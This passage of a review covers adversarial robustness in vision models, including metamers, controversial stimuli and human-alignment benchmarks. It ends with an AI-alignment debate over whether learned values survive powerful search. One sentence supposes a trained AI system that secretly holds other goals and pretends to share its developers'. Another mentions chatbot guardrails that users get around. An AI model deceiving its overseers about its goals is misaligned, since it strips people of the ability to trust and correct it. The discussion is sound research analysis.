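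| Network | Robust accuracy | No added term | Natural look favoured | Resemblance penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, adversarially trained | 52.9% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 1.3% |
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 50.9% | 63.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
| InceptionV3, adversarially trained | 51.0% | 23.3% | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| VGG16, adversarially trained | 48.4% | 0.3% | 41.4% | 1.0% |
| Same four, standard training | 0% | 0% | 21% to 27% | 0% to 1.3% |

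With the last kind of term, almost every network seemed to share almost nothing with people, and the highest score was 14%, for an adversarially trained ResNet50 on ImageNet. A term that favours a natural look raises scores, even for standard networks. Without an added term, four networks with nearly equal robust accuracy scored between 0.3% and 82.8%, so robust accuracy is a poor guide to this score.

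In the invented dog-and-cat program, a search that penalises resemblance could find an image with an outline of −1 and a texture of 0.15. The image would still score 5, but it would have the outline of an average cat. This particular method would not work on the version that uses only the outline. Real robust networks use many features, though, and a search can change whatever a layer ignores.

In a human survey, workers saw an image made without an added term and chose whether it looked more like the photograph or the starting noise. They chose the photograph 93% to 99.5% of the time for adversarially trained ImageNet networks, and at most 5% of the time for standard networks. This test is easy to pass because the image only has to look more like the photograph than like the noise. In a harder version, workers correctly matched images from the adversarially trained networks to one of three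 similar photographs 88% to 97% of the time.

LPIPS ranked the networks in much the same order as people did, but its scores were lower. The adversarially trained ImageNet networks scored only 53% to 59% on LPIPS, so the low scores in the table may be underestimates.

The surveys did not include images made with the term that penalises resemblance. The search for those images raised LPIPS directly, and optimising a measure based on neural networks may produce images that score as more different than people would judge them to be. The published examples from robust networks look nothing like their photographs, so the effect is real, but the exact percentages are uncertain. Adding a term can also make the activations match less closely, as Feather and colleagues found with a smoothness term.

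Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to compare models without adding a term to the objective that generates the images. If the term favours natural images, a model's score includes what the researcher added. If it penalises resemblance, every model scores near zero and they can't be ranked. This is good advice for comparing models, but the claim that a representation agrees with human perception is stronger and depends on the worst case, as robust accuracy does.

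Even without the added term, the search depends on the network being tested, because it follows that network's gradients. Robust networks tend to have perceptually aligned gradients, so the search may be more likely to produce recognisable shapes when it is run on them. Some of the benefit of adversarial training could therefore come from which metamers the search finds easily. Feather and colleagues say they know of no reason to expect such a bias between models, but they can't exclude it.

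### Stretching an image at different depths

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, by Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), looks for images at the edge of what a network will classify as a given object. Its method, Stretch-and-Squeeze (SnS), keeps the activation of one output unit, such as the one for "cup", close to its value for a reference image while moving the activations at some earlier stage as far as possible from their values for that image. An SnS image therefore has to match the reference on only one unit, rather than on a whole layer as a metamer does.

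The program searches with an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. The algorithm proposes codes, an image generator turns them into pictures, and the algorithm bases the next round on the codes that best meet both aims. Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Stretching a middle layer mostly changed texture and colour, and stretching a deep layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

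Twenty-five people classified such images into 12 categories after seeing each for 50 milliseconds. They recognised images from an adversarially trained ResNet50 more easily than those from a standard one at all three depths. This advantage shrank as the stretching moved deeper, because recognition of the adversarially trained network's images fell, while the standard network's images were easiest to recognise when the stretching was deepest.

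Six other network architectures, each in a standard and a robust version, classified a larger set of the same kinds of image. The table shows their average accuracy; guessing would give 8%.

| Where the image was stretched | Standard ResNet50, judged by robust networks | Robust ResNet50, judged by robust networks | Standard ResNet50, judged by standard networks | Robust ResNet50, judged by standard networks |
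|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 22% | 94% | 40% | 84% |
| Middle layer | 26% | 86% | 48% | 72% |
| Deep layer | 64% | 89% | 78% | 72% |

To robust judges, the robust network's lead fell from 71 points to 25. To standard judges, it disappeared.

A robust network's output unit for "cup" apparently responds to some combinations of deep features that people don't see as a cup. This would not be surprising, since adversarial training only checks labels close to training images, and SnS is designed to move far from them. The pattern may depend on the type of adversarial training. The networks in the table were trained against $\ell_2$ attacks. When Tausani and colleagues generated images with a network trained against max-norm attacks, similarly trained networks recognised them equally well or better as the stretching went deeper. They did not test those images on people.

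The standard network's good results at the deep layer, 64% and 78%, are probably inflated by the image generator. The generator was trained on natural images and can hardly produce the fine static that fills a standard network's metamers, so it works much like an added term that favours a natural look. The comparison between the two networks is still informative because both used the same generator.

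Tausani and colleagues also made ordinary metamers from the same photographs, and the results look quite different. Robust judges recognised 99% of the robust network's late-layer metamers and 12% of the standard network's. This seems to confirm the earlier experiments, but the standard network's metamers matched their photographs too poorly to be good evidence of what the layer treats as the same. At that layer, they were on average 357 units from their photographs, almost as far apart as two photographs of the same category (385). For the robust network, the figures were 8 and 239. Feather and colleagues' images, most of which matched closely, therefore remain the better evidence on standard networks.

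### What a recognisable metamer can establish

The result is easier to interpret when people fail to recognise the image than when they succeed. If an image closely matches a photograph's activations in one layer of a model but people see only noise, that layer has lost information that people rely on, and no later layer can restore it. The layer therefore cannot fully account for how people recognise objects, though it may still capture part of what the brain does.

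People's success at recognising a model's metamers may mean very little. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that simply copied its input would pass perfectly, because the only image that matches a photograph's pixels is the photograph. Early layers pass for nearly the same reason. Yet a classifier that uses copied pixels can still be fooled by any small attack. Recognisable metamers are informative when they come from a late layer that has discarded a lot and they differ visibly from the photograph, because the layer must have kept something that people also use. Even then, they show this only for the metamers that the search found, and they don't show that the activations barely change under a small perturbation.

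People may also fail to recognise images matched at a late layer because the brain and the model use different strategies. Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain might keep information about pose or lighting and represent it separately from the object's identity. People could then recognise a dog from any angle without any stage of vision treating all those views as the same. A network trained on a single task has less need to keep this extra information.

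All these tests start with images that a model can't tell apart and check whether people can. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) instead search for human metamers directly. Their program alters a photograph in directions taken from the features of a robust ResNet50, asks a participant to tell the result from the original, and uses the answers to choose the next image. It gradually finds how far each feature can change before the participant notices.

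People were less sensitive to changes in features from the network's first layer than to changes in features from its last layers, when the changes were measured relative to how much each feature varies between photographs. Kamao and colleagues take this as a sign that the network agrees with people less at the early stages. This doesn't contradict the finding that metamers become unrecognisable at late layers, because the features were summaries of texture and people had to spot a difference rather than name an object. An early layer can respond to differences that people miss even though its metamers are easy to recognise, and a test that only shows people a model's metamers would not reveal this.

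## Whether robust models draw category boundaries where people do

People and models can also differ over where one category ends and the next begins. As a picture of a lion gradually changes into one of a golden retriever, a person and a model may switch from "lion" to "golden retriever" at different points. Attacks with a small perturbation budget reveal little about this difference. Researchers test for it with controversial stimuli, images optimised so that two models confidently disagree about their class. At most one of the models can be right, so any clear human answer is evidence against at least one of them.

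### Setting models against each other

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced the method for small images. They chose models $A$ and $B$ and two classes, such as 7 and 3, and started from random noise. In its simplest form, the search changes the image $x$ to raise the score

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(7 \mid x),\; p_B(3 \mid x)\,\}$$

The score is high only when both models are confident. If $A$ gives "7" a probability of 95% and $B$ gives "3" only 10%, the score is 0.10, and the search has to raise $B$'s probability. Unlike an ordinary attack, this method doesn't have to assume that the altered image keeps its original label, because people judge the finished image.

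In one experiment, 30 people saw 720 controversial images made with nine models that classify digits, and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely it was that each image contained each digit. In another, 60 people did the same for images made with seven CIFAR-10 classifiers. Golan and colleagues then measured how well each model's probabilities correlated with each person's ratings.

Images that two standard models classified differently mostly looked meaningless to people, so both models were wrong. When one of the two models was adversarially trained, people tended to agree with it. On digits, this was true only of a model trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, while a model trained against max-norm attacks did no better than the standard ones. On CIFAR-10, models trained against either kind of attack predicted people's ratings better than any standard model did.

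The models that best predicted people's judgements learn what images of each class look like, as well as how to tell the classes apart. Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may work partly this way. The best model for digits was ABS, which Schott and colleagues had proposed as a robust classifier, and the best for CIFAR-10 was JEM-20, a hybrid model. But JEM-20's lead was narrow. On the controversial images alone, it did not differ significantly from the adversarially trained models, and a standard network first trained on ImageNet best predicted people's answers to ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

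Adversarial training seems to move a model's category boundaries closer to people's. The best way to find out how close they get is to test robust models against each other.

### Four robust models and sixty people

Earlier attempts changed pixels directly, and people often couldn't recognise anything in the resulting images. These images show that a model is overconfident, but they are a poor test of its category boundaries, because a classifier learns to tell dogs from lions, not dogs from meaningless patterns. In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues published a test that avoids this problem by using BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs.

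Their search adjusts 130 numbers that control the generator. Two of them set the mix of the two classes, and the other 128 determine everything else about the picture. If $x(u)$ is the picture generated from the numbers $u$, and the two models are to see classes $a$ and $b$, the search minimises

$$L(u) = -\log p_1(a \mid x(u)) - \log p_2(b \mid x(u))$$

An evolutionary algorithm tries 22 versions at a time and bases the next round on the best ones. It doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't interfere with its search.

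Reznik and colleagues used two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-L. All four had adversarial training on ImageNet with a max-norm budget of 4/255, and their robust accuracy at that budget ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. There were eight image classes, four of them animals, such as lion and golden retriever, and four of them vehicles, such as race car and container ship. The researchers paired each of the six pairs of models with each of the 56 ordered pairs of classes and made three images for each combination, 1,008 in total.

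Sixty people each classified 168 of the images online, with no time limit, and ten people judged every image. They chose between the two labels the models had given, without knowing where the labels came from, and marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. On the images made to split a model from one of the others, its choice matched a person's choice at these rates:

| Model | Agreement with people |
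|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

None of these rates differs significantly from the 50% that coin tosses would achieve.

### How predictable people are

Low agreement between a model and people would mean little if the people had been guessing. Researchers therefore estimate a human noise ceiling, the best agreement any model could reach given that people differ among themselves. Reznik and colleagues estimated the lower bound by predicting each person's answer from the majority answer of the other nine people who saw the image, and the upper bound by using the majority answer of all ten.

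If nine people choose "lion" and one chooses "golden retriever", both methods predict nine of the ten answers correctly. They differ only when people split five to five. The other nine people then favour the opposite answer by five to four, whichever person is being predicted, so every prediction is wrong under the lower bound, while half are right under the upper bound. Over all 1,008 images, the two bounds were 85.9% and 88.1%, which implies that people split evenly on about 4% of the images.

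On the images made to target each of the four models, the lower bound was between 85.0% and 86.8%, so people mostly knew what they were seeing, or at least agreed with each other. The models did no better on the clearest images. Where all ten people agreed, the four models matched them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people marked their answers as certain, the models matched those answers 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority choice of the other people matched them about 93% of the time.

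A finer measure also accounts for how confident the person and the model were. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. ResNet-101 scored 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15, both significantly above zero, but the two transformers' scores were not. The convolutional networks therefore had some tendency to be less confident when they disagreed with people.

### What the design did and did not force

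Part of the near-chance result follows from arithmetic. On images made so that two models disagree, a person who must choose one of the two labels agrees with exactly one model, so the pair's agreement rates add up to 100%. Each of the four models was in three pairs, all with the same number of images, so the four overall rates must average 50%, as they do. Two models that almost always agreed with people would also average 50% on the rare images they labelled differently.

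But each separate model could have scored far above or below 50%. Reznik and colleagues showed this by simulating participants whose choices followed one model's predictions, with enough randomness added to match the disagreement among the real participants. That model's predictions matched the simulated choices 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, even on images made to target it. If one of the four models had drawn its boundaries where people do, it would have scored about 87%, and the other three would have averaged less than 38%. In the experiment, no model stood out, and the most uneven split within any single pair was 57.9% to 42.1%.

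The result therefore shows that none of these models is much closer to people than the others, and that a search can readily find pictures that people classify consistently but a given robust model confidently misclassifies. Models that the search did not target give a better measure of how far robust models in general are from people.

When each of the four models classified the images made with the other three, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Reznik and colleagues then tested another 17 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard, excluding any built on the models used in the search or closely related to them. Their agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%.

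| Comparison on the same 1,008 images | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 81.3% |
| One of the 17 models with a person | 67.3% |
| One of the 17 models with another | 67.2% |

The 14-point gap between the first two rows is better evidence than the near-chance figures, because it compares one model with one person. A robust model scores 17.3 points above chance (50%), a little over half the 31.3 points that another person scores. The models also agree with each other no more than they agree with people, so they don't share a single set of boundaries that differs from people's. This fits the metamer experiments, in which many of the mismatches with people were specific to one network.

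The comparison still favours people in one respect, because the images were selected to divide robust models, not people. A fair counterpart would be a search for images on which one person disagrees with everyone else. But the search used here may test 22 pictures in each of up to 500 rounds, so a person would have to judge as many as 11,000 pictures to produce one image. Reznik and colleagues note Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's 2015 suggestion that people may have such individual vulnerabilities too, hidden because nobody can target a single observer in this way. Reznik's team therefore can't tell whether the mistakes found by targeting a model have a human equivalent.

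The paper lists other limits too. All the models were trained against max-norm attacks at 4/255, and other kinds of robust training might give different results. The study used ready-made models with different training methods and only one copy of each, so differences between them could come from the architecture, the training or the random starting weights. It included no standard models, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that people side with robust models over standard ones. A robust model's boundaries can be closer to people's than a standard model's and still be far from them.

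### Boundaries far from any photograph

A model can be robust and still put its boundaries in odd places because adversarial training penalises wrong labels only within the budget around each training photograph. A max-norm budget of 4/255 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels allows a total $\ell_2$ change of at most 6.1, while two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, according to Gaziv and colleagues. Most of the space between photographs is therefore outside the range of the training attacks, and the model's labels there depend on how the network extrapolates.

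In an invented one-dimensional example, a picture changes from a lion at 0 to a golden retriever at 1. All the photographs of lions lie below 0.2, all those of retrievers lie above 0.8, and the perturbation budget is 0.1. A perfectly robust model must answer "lion" up to 0.3 and "golden retriever" from 0.7, but it can switch anywhere in between. Suppose people switch at 0.5, model A at 0.35 and model B at 0.65. Both models classify every photograph correctly and resist every allowed attack.

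The controversial images are those between 0.35 and 0.65, which A labels "golden retriever" and B labels "lion". People's labels match B's on the lower half of this range and A's on the upper half, so each model scores 50% if the images are evenly spread. A third model that switches at 0.55 would differ from people only between 0.5 and 0.55 and would score 83%. This is the same pattern as in the experiment, where agreement with people was at chance for the targeted models and higher for the rest, yet none of the three models in the example switches where people do.

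On this account, a model with higher robust accuracy at the same budget need not agree more with people. Reznik and colleagues found no sign of such a relationship. Across the 17 additional models, they tested whether two measures of agreement with people correlated with model size, accuracy on unaltered photographs or accuracy under attack. All six correlations lay between −0.31 and 0.15, and none was significant. Seventeen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a strong one would probably have been visible.

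### Changes that a robust model wrongly ignores

A larger budget would cover more of the space between photographs, but it can force the model to make mistakes. If an allowed change turns a 3 into a 5, a model that keeps answering "3" passes the robustness test and is wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* calls this excessive invariance. For a norm-bounded change $\delta$ and a model $f$, the failure is

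$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad\text{although people give } x+\delta \text{ and } x \text{ different labels}$$

The paper argues that no budget avoids both this failure and ordinary adversarial images as long as the norm disagrees with human judgement. Suppose the smallest change that turns a particular 3 into a 5 measures 0.35, while a harmless change in the thickness of its strokes measures 0.5. A model with a budget of 0.3 may still misread the thicker 3, and raising the budget to 0.5 would require it to label the 5 as a 3. A distance measure that always ranked pictures as people do would solve the problem, but it would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could classify every picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

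To make images of this kind, the researchers took 100 handwritten digits from the MNIST test set. For each, a program found the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the budget. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. With a max-norm budget of 0.4, which lets each pixel change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program succeeded on 37% of the digits. One of the researchers, using an image editor by hand with the same budget, succeeded on 88% of 50 digits.

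One model tested on these images came with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can move its answer away from the correct label. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the change makes people see a different digit. On the 100 automatically generated images, the model kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

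The next table includes only images whose class had changed for people. It shows how often each model gave the new label.

| Model | Changes of up to 0.3 | Changes of up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 0% | 16% |
| ABS | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS, a variant of ABS | 0% | 8% |

These figures come from small sets of images, and even the standard network did badly. But ABS, which best predicted people's digit ratings in the controversial-stimuli experiment, did worse here than the standard network. How closely a model matches people evidently depends on which differences the test measures.

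A model can learn to ignore changes that matter and still do well on ordinary test digits because, according to the paper, tidy datasets contain overly robust features. These features predict the label within the dataset, even after very large changes to an image, but have little to do with the class. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels helps to pick out an 8, but an 8 can be drawn with more or fewer, and a different set of digits might not have the same pattern. When the researchers also rotated and shifted the training digits, robust models agreed with people more often, though still less often than a standard network did.

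How much of this applies to photographs depends on the budget. A budget of 0.4 is far above the usual 8/255 and nearly enough to turn every digit grey. But the researchers found that even digit classifiers adversarially trained with budgets below 0.1 ignored more of these meaningful changes than a standard network did. They also cite earlier work in which max-norm changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Even at 8/255, a model with perfect robust accuracy would have to ignore the changes that deceived most of Bartoldson and colleagues' judges, so most people would disagree with its answers on those images.

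Excessive invariance is a property of a model's labels. According to the paper, it implies nothing about earlier layers, which may still encode the change from 3 to 5 even if the output stays the same.

### Larger perturbations that fall in the wrong places

If models resist attack because they use the features people use, then across large collections of models, those that rely more on these features should be more resistant. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested this on 283 networks in *Adversarial Alignment*. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they found the smallest perturbation that changed each network's answer. They measured its $\ell_2$ size and how well its location matched maps from the ClickMe project, in which people marked the parts of an object that matter for recognising it, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels.

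More accurate standard networks needed larger perturbations to fool them, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between ImageNet accuracy and perturbation size. But the perturbations also matched the human maps less well as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.53. The average match was 0.38 for a network with 79.0% accuracy and −0.15 for one of the most accurate networks, at 89.6%. The negative value means that attacks on that network tended to avoid the parts people rely on.

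The method limits this result in two ways. First, the attack took only three gradient steps at each size it tried, so a stronger attack would probably have found smaller perturbations, perhaps more so for some architectures than others. However, the results were similar with max-norm attacks and in a very small test with a stronger attack. Second, the comparison with ClickMe measures only where a perturbation falls, so static spread over a monkey's face would count as well matched even though nobody could recognise anything in the static.

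Adversarially trained networks were a partial exception. Fooling them took large perturbations, which matched the human maps moderately well, but their ImageNet accuracy was low. Linsley and colleagues did better with the neural harmonizer, which adds a term to the loss that pushes the network's gradients towards the ClickMe maps. Changing a harmonised ResNet-50's answer took an average perturbation of 14.7, compared with 24.0 for an adversarially trained one, but the harmonised network was 14% more accurate on ImageNet. Attacks on harmonised networks also matched the human maps best. The harmonizer trains for something close to this match, since attacks follow the gradients it shapes. The increase in perturbation size from harmonising a network is more informative, because the extra term does not reward it.

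*Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a follow-up by the same group (Feng, Linsley and colleagues), reports that adversarial training and harmonisation both make the perturbations larger and more closely matched to human features, but that only the harmonised models kept their accuracy.

### Whether more human-like models are harder to fool

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested whether a model's likeness to people predicts its robustness to attack. They used 144 models and 105 tests from Brain-Score, a public collection for comparing models with biological vision. One group of tests compares a model's activations with brain recordings, another compares its answers with people's, and a third measures its performance on tasks such as recognising blurred images. Hoak and colleagues averaged each model's scores within each group and compared the averages with its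 accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each average explained.

| Average score on | Budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Task performance | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

None of these relationships was statistically significant at the largest budget, which was only a quarter of the one usually used for ImageNet. The researchers chose small budgets because larger ones would have reduced many models' accuracy to almost zero, leaving nothing to compare.

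Some individual tests correlated with robustness more strongly than the averages did. Models tended to be more robust if their responses to textures were more like those of an early visual area, or if they classified objects by shape when shape and texture conflicted. Hoak and colleagues conclude that robustness goes with particular kinds of likeness to biological vision, though not with likeness in general. This is reasonable, but 105 tests at three budgets make 315 correlations, and some would look strong by chance. The most robust models also clustered tightly in their scores across the tests, which Hoak and colleagues take as a sign that robustness depends on specific kinds of likeness. The cluster could equally arise because models with adversarial training resemble each other.

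There is separate evidence that robust models draw category boundaries where people do. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) compared models with recordings from two macaques. The animals viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight categories while electrodes recorded 100 neurons in each animal, in two areas of the visual cortex that contribute to object recognition.

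Decision variable correlation measures whether two systems find the same images easy or hard to classify. Take cars and planes. For each system, the researchers find the weighted sum of activations $w^\top \phi(x)$ that best separates the two categories. They then correlate the two systems' sums over images from just one category:

$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}_{x \,\in\, \text{cars}}\left(w_1^\top \phi_1(x),\; w_2^\top \phi_2(x)\right)$$

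The correlation is high if both systems represent the same cars as the most plane-like, but it can be zero even if both classify every car correctly. Qian and colleagues averaged the correlation over all pairs of categories and corrected it for noise in the recordings.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard models with the monkeys | 0.29 |
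| 9 adversarially trained models with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained models with each other | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made models much more similar to each other but did not make them more similar to the monkeys. Among the standard models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were less similar to the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70), and models trained on much larger datasets scored only 0.24.

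This seems to conflict with the experiments in which robust models controlled neurons in macaques better than standard models did, but the two kinds of test use different images. Qian and colleagues used ordinary renderings of objects. These would hardly reveal a model's wrong reliance on fine detail, as in Wang and colleagues' account of prediction and control. Adversarial training may therefore correct that reliance without changing how models judge normal examples.

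Qian and colleagues used only two monkeys and a small number of neurons, so 0.57 is a rough estimate of how alike two animals are. The method also assumes that the brain reads out its activity in the best linear way. They add that the objects may matter less to monkeys than to people, so the result may not carry over to human vision.

### Training on people's judgements of similarity

Another approach, used in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), is to teach a model directly how people group things. Two of the researchers, Lampinen and Greff (2025), explain the method in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*. The method relies on a task in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, while many vision models choose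 the cat because of its background or texture.

The existing collection of human choices, called THINGS, covers only a few thousand pictures. A large model trained on so few would memorise them and lose other skills. The team therefore worked in three steps:

1. They kept a pretrained vision model fixed and trained a small added part on the human choices.
2. They used the result as a stand-in for people, to generate millions of odd-one-out choices for a million other pictures.
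3. They trained further models on those choices.

The training moved the activations for two dogs closer together and those for an owl and a truck further apart. The new models agreed with people much more often on several similarity tests, including one with new human data. They were also less certain about the choices that took people longer.

Unlike adversarial training with a small perturbation budget, this method shapes the relations between pictures that are far apart. It might therefore improve a model's category boundaries, although an odd-one-out test doesn't measure where those boundaries lie. Lampinen and Greff also call the models more robust, meaning that the models learn new categories from single examples and cope better when the type of image changes. Neither test involves an attacker. A model could arrange dogs, owls and trucks much as people do, and a change of 4/255 could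 still move its activations from one group to another.

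## What recognisable images say about whether AI systems learn human concepts

People who worry about advanced AI ask whether a system could learn the concept of a good outcome for people, which is much harder than "dog" or "lion". Some take convincing computer-generated faces as a sign that networks can learn complicated human concepts with nothing vital missing. Others reply that adversarial images show that a network can agree with people on nearly every ordinary case and still have learned a different concept.

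### Noses and boredom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2009 that human value is fragile. A description of what people want could lead to a terrible future by leaving out just one thing. If it left out boredom, a powerful AI system might fill the future with repeats of one otherwise perfect moment.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that this example only shows what happens when a component of value drops to zero. Faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look normal, but networks that learn from photographs of faces generate faces with noses. Grace shows eight pictures from a face-generating website, without picking the best ones, and says that almost none of the site's faces are obviously misshapen, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. An adult who writes down human values from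 memory may leave out boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but she expects a network that learns from many examples to make smaller errors.

Small errors in the values a system learns may be acceptable because people's values also differ from one another. For safety, the learned values must be close enough to those the developer intends, but they need not match exactly. Grace expects more data to bring them closer. She allows for one exception, in which training accidentally produces a system that has other goals and pretends to share ours. That system's values could be arbitrarily far from the intended ones.

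Her argument resembles the inference from recognisable adversarial images to a human-like representation. In both cases, people recognise a picture that a network helped to make and conclude that the network has learned the concept.

### Typical faces and the most face-like image

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the faces would impress him only if the image a network scored as *most* face-like also looked like a human face.

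The website produces typical faces with a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures. The generator was trained alongside a discriminator, a second network that learned to distinguish those pictures from real photographs and is not needed after training. Soares's test would instead search all possible images for the one that a face-recognising network scores highest. This is an adversarial attack without a perturbation budget.

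Defenders of Grace's argument answered that nobody uses generators this way. A generator produces an ordinary face even when all its random inputs are set to zero, the most probable setting. Diffusion models also sample from a range of realistic pictures, and larger models produce more realistic ones.

The two sides are describing different operations. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an image or plan $x$ in the training data, and $s(x)$ is a learned score for how good it is, then

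$$\text{sampling: } x \sim p(x) \qquad\qquad \text{searching: } x^* = \arg\max_x s(x)$$

A system that imitates what people usually do can rely on sampling. But the most typical essay won't satisfy someone who wants an excellent one, and a system meant to find better plans than people do has to do some searching.

Rare errors in a learned score matter much more when a system searches through many plans. Suppose the score is accurate for nearly every plan, but one plan in a million gets the highest possible score even though it would be a disaster. A system that considers ten random plans has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding such a plan. A system that considers ten million will almost certainly find one, and will choose it because of its score. Gradients make the search faster, as adversarial attacks on images show.

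Zack Davis describes a purer case in his 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million random test points. Yet its boundary was in the wrong place along most of its axes, either inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one.

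Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the space has 500 dimensions and the network answers "inner" whenever

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i x_i^2 < 1$$

Along axis $i$, the boundary is at a distance of $1/\sqrt{\alpha_i}$, which falls between the spheres only if $\alpha_i$ is between 0.59 and 1. Suppose half of the 500 weights are 0.3 and half are 1.2, so that all of them are outside this range. A random point's length is spread over all the dimensions, so its weighted sum of squares is close to the average weight, 0.75, times the squared radius. This is about 0.75 for the inner sphere and 1.27 for the outer one, both on the correct side of 1. The model would misclassify fewer than one random point in ten million, but anyone who searches along a single axis will find an error immediately.

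A system can also combine sampling and searching by preferring plans that score well and are not too unusual:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\, s(x) + \lambda \log p(x) \,\big]$$

A large λ keeps the result close to the training data, where the score is most reliable, but rules out good plans that nobody has tried. A small λ lets the system find unusual plans, but some of them may score well only because of errors in the score. Image generators show a similar trade-off. When users make them follow a classifier more strongly, the pictures score higher but look less realistic.

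Vision researchers have run a test close to Soares's, using object classes instead of faces. Standard networks fail it, as Soares would expect, but adversarially trained ones often produce a recognisable object, so his objection doesn't hold for every network. The result also depends on the search objective, as Nanda and colleagues found with metamers.

### Whether training can remove the errors

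Davis accepts that a score that is right on almost all natural inputs is unsafe as the target of an enormous search, but asks whether better training could make it reliable. Davis calls a classifier robust if its answer changes only when a person's would too, so an adversarial image that people can recognise is a sign that training has succeeded. The main evidence is the altered digits from Mądry and colleagues, and Gaziv and colleagues' finding that attacks on robust models also change people's answers. Davis, who claims no expertise, takes this to suggest that adversarial images come mostly from non-robust features and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and that better methods, perhaps with more computing power, could remove them.

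The title of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* refers to a disagreement from 2018. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had proposed using trusted AI assistants to help people supervise the training of stronger ones. The plan relied partly on training these systems on inputs chosen to make them misbehave. In a comment that the essay quotes at length, Yudkowsky responded to a summary of the plan and named the difficulty of robust learning as one of two critical points of disagreement.

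Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learned. These are inputs that look normal by the standards of the training data but get the wrong answer. He did not think any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. He also did not expect anyone to have a competitive training method by the time people were trying to build general AI through machine learning that left no squiggles a powerful intelligence could find. He would still have recommended giving Goodfellow $1 billion to work on the problem if Goodfellow could use it.

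Christiano replied that a network probably needs more capacity, and therefore more data, to correctly classify every perturbation of a natural image than to correctly classify most. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

For a fixed perturbation budget, later results favour Christiano's view, because robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen greatly since 2017 even though attacks have become stronger.

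But Yudkowsky's prediction was about competitive methods and any error that a powerful search could find. Robust models are still less accurate than the best ordinary ones on unaltered photographs, and Reznik and colleagues' search easily found realistic pictures that robust models classified differently from people. These pictures don't contradict Christiano's narrower claim, because they weren't small perturbations of photographs, but errors of this kind matter more for a system that searches widely.

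### Adversarial images as a small alignment problem

Stanislav Fort, also writing in 2024, drew a more pessimistic lesson from adversarial images. People can recognise a tortoise but can't write down how they do it, so developers try to pass the ability on through labelled examples. Fort sees the attempt to give AI systems human values as the same kind of task. In vision, the trained model classifies ordinary pictures as people do, and even pictures with a lot of random noise, but an attacker can quickly find pictures that it classifies differently. Images have so many dimensions that there can be an enormous number of these errors even though they are too rare to find by chance.

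Fort expects more general AI systems to have similar hidden errors, and argues that researchers should solve the vision problem first because it is smaller and has good benchmarks. He thinks adversarial training only patches errors one at a time, and compares it to the safety guardrails that chatbot users regularly get around. Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many defences, told an AI safety workshop that year that his field had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made no progress. The rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that this is too harsh, but most of that rise came from the adversarial training that Fort wants to replace. His alternative, Ensemble everything everywhere, lost most of its apparent robustness to an adaptive attack. That result supports his view that the problem is hard, but not his hope that ideas from biology would lead to quick progress.

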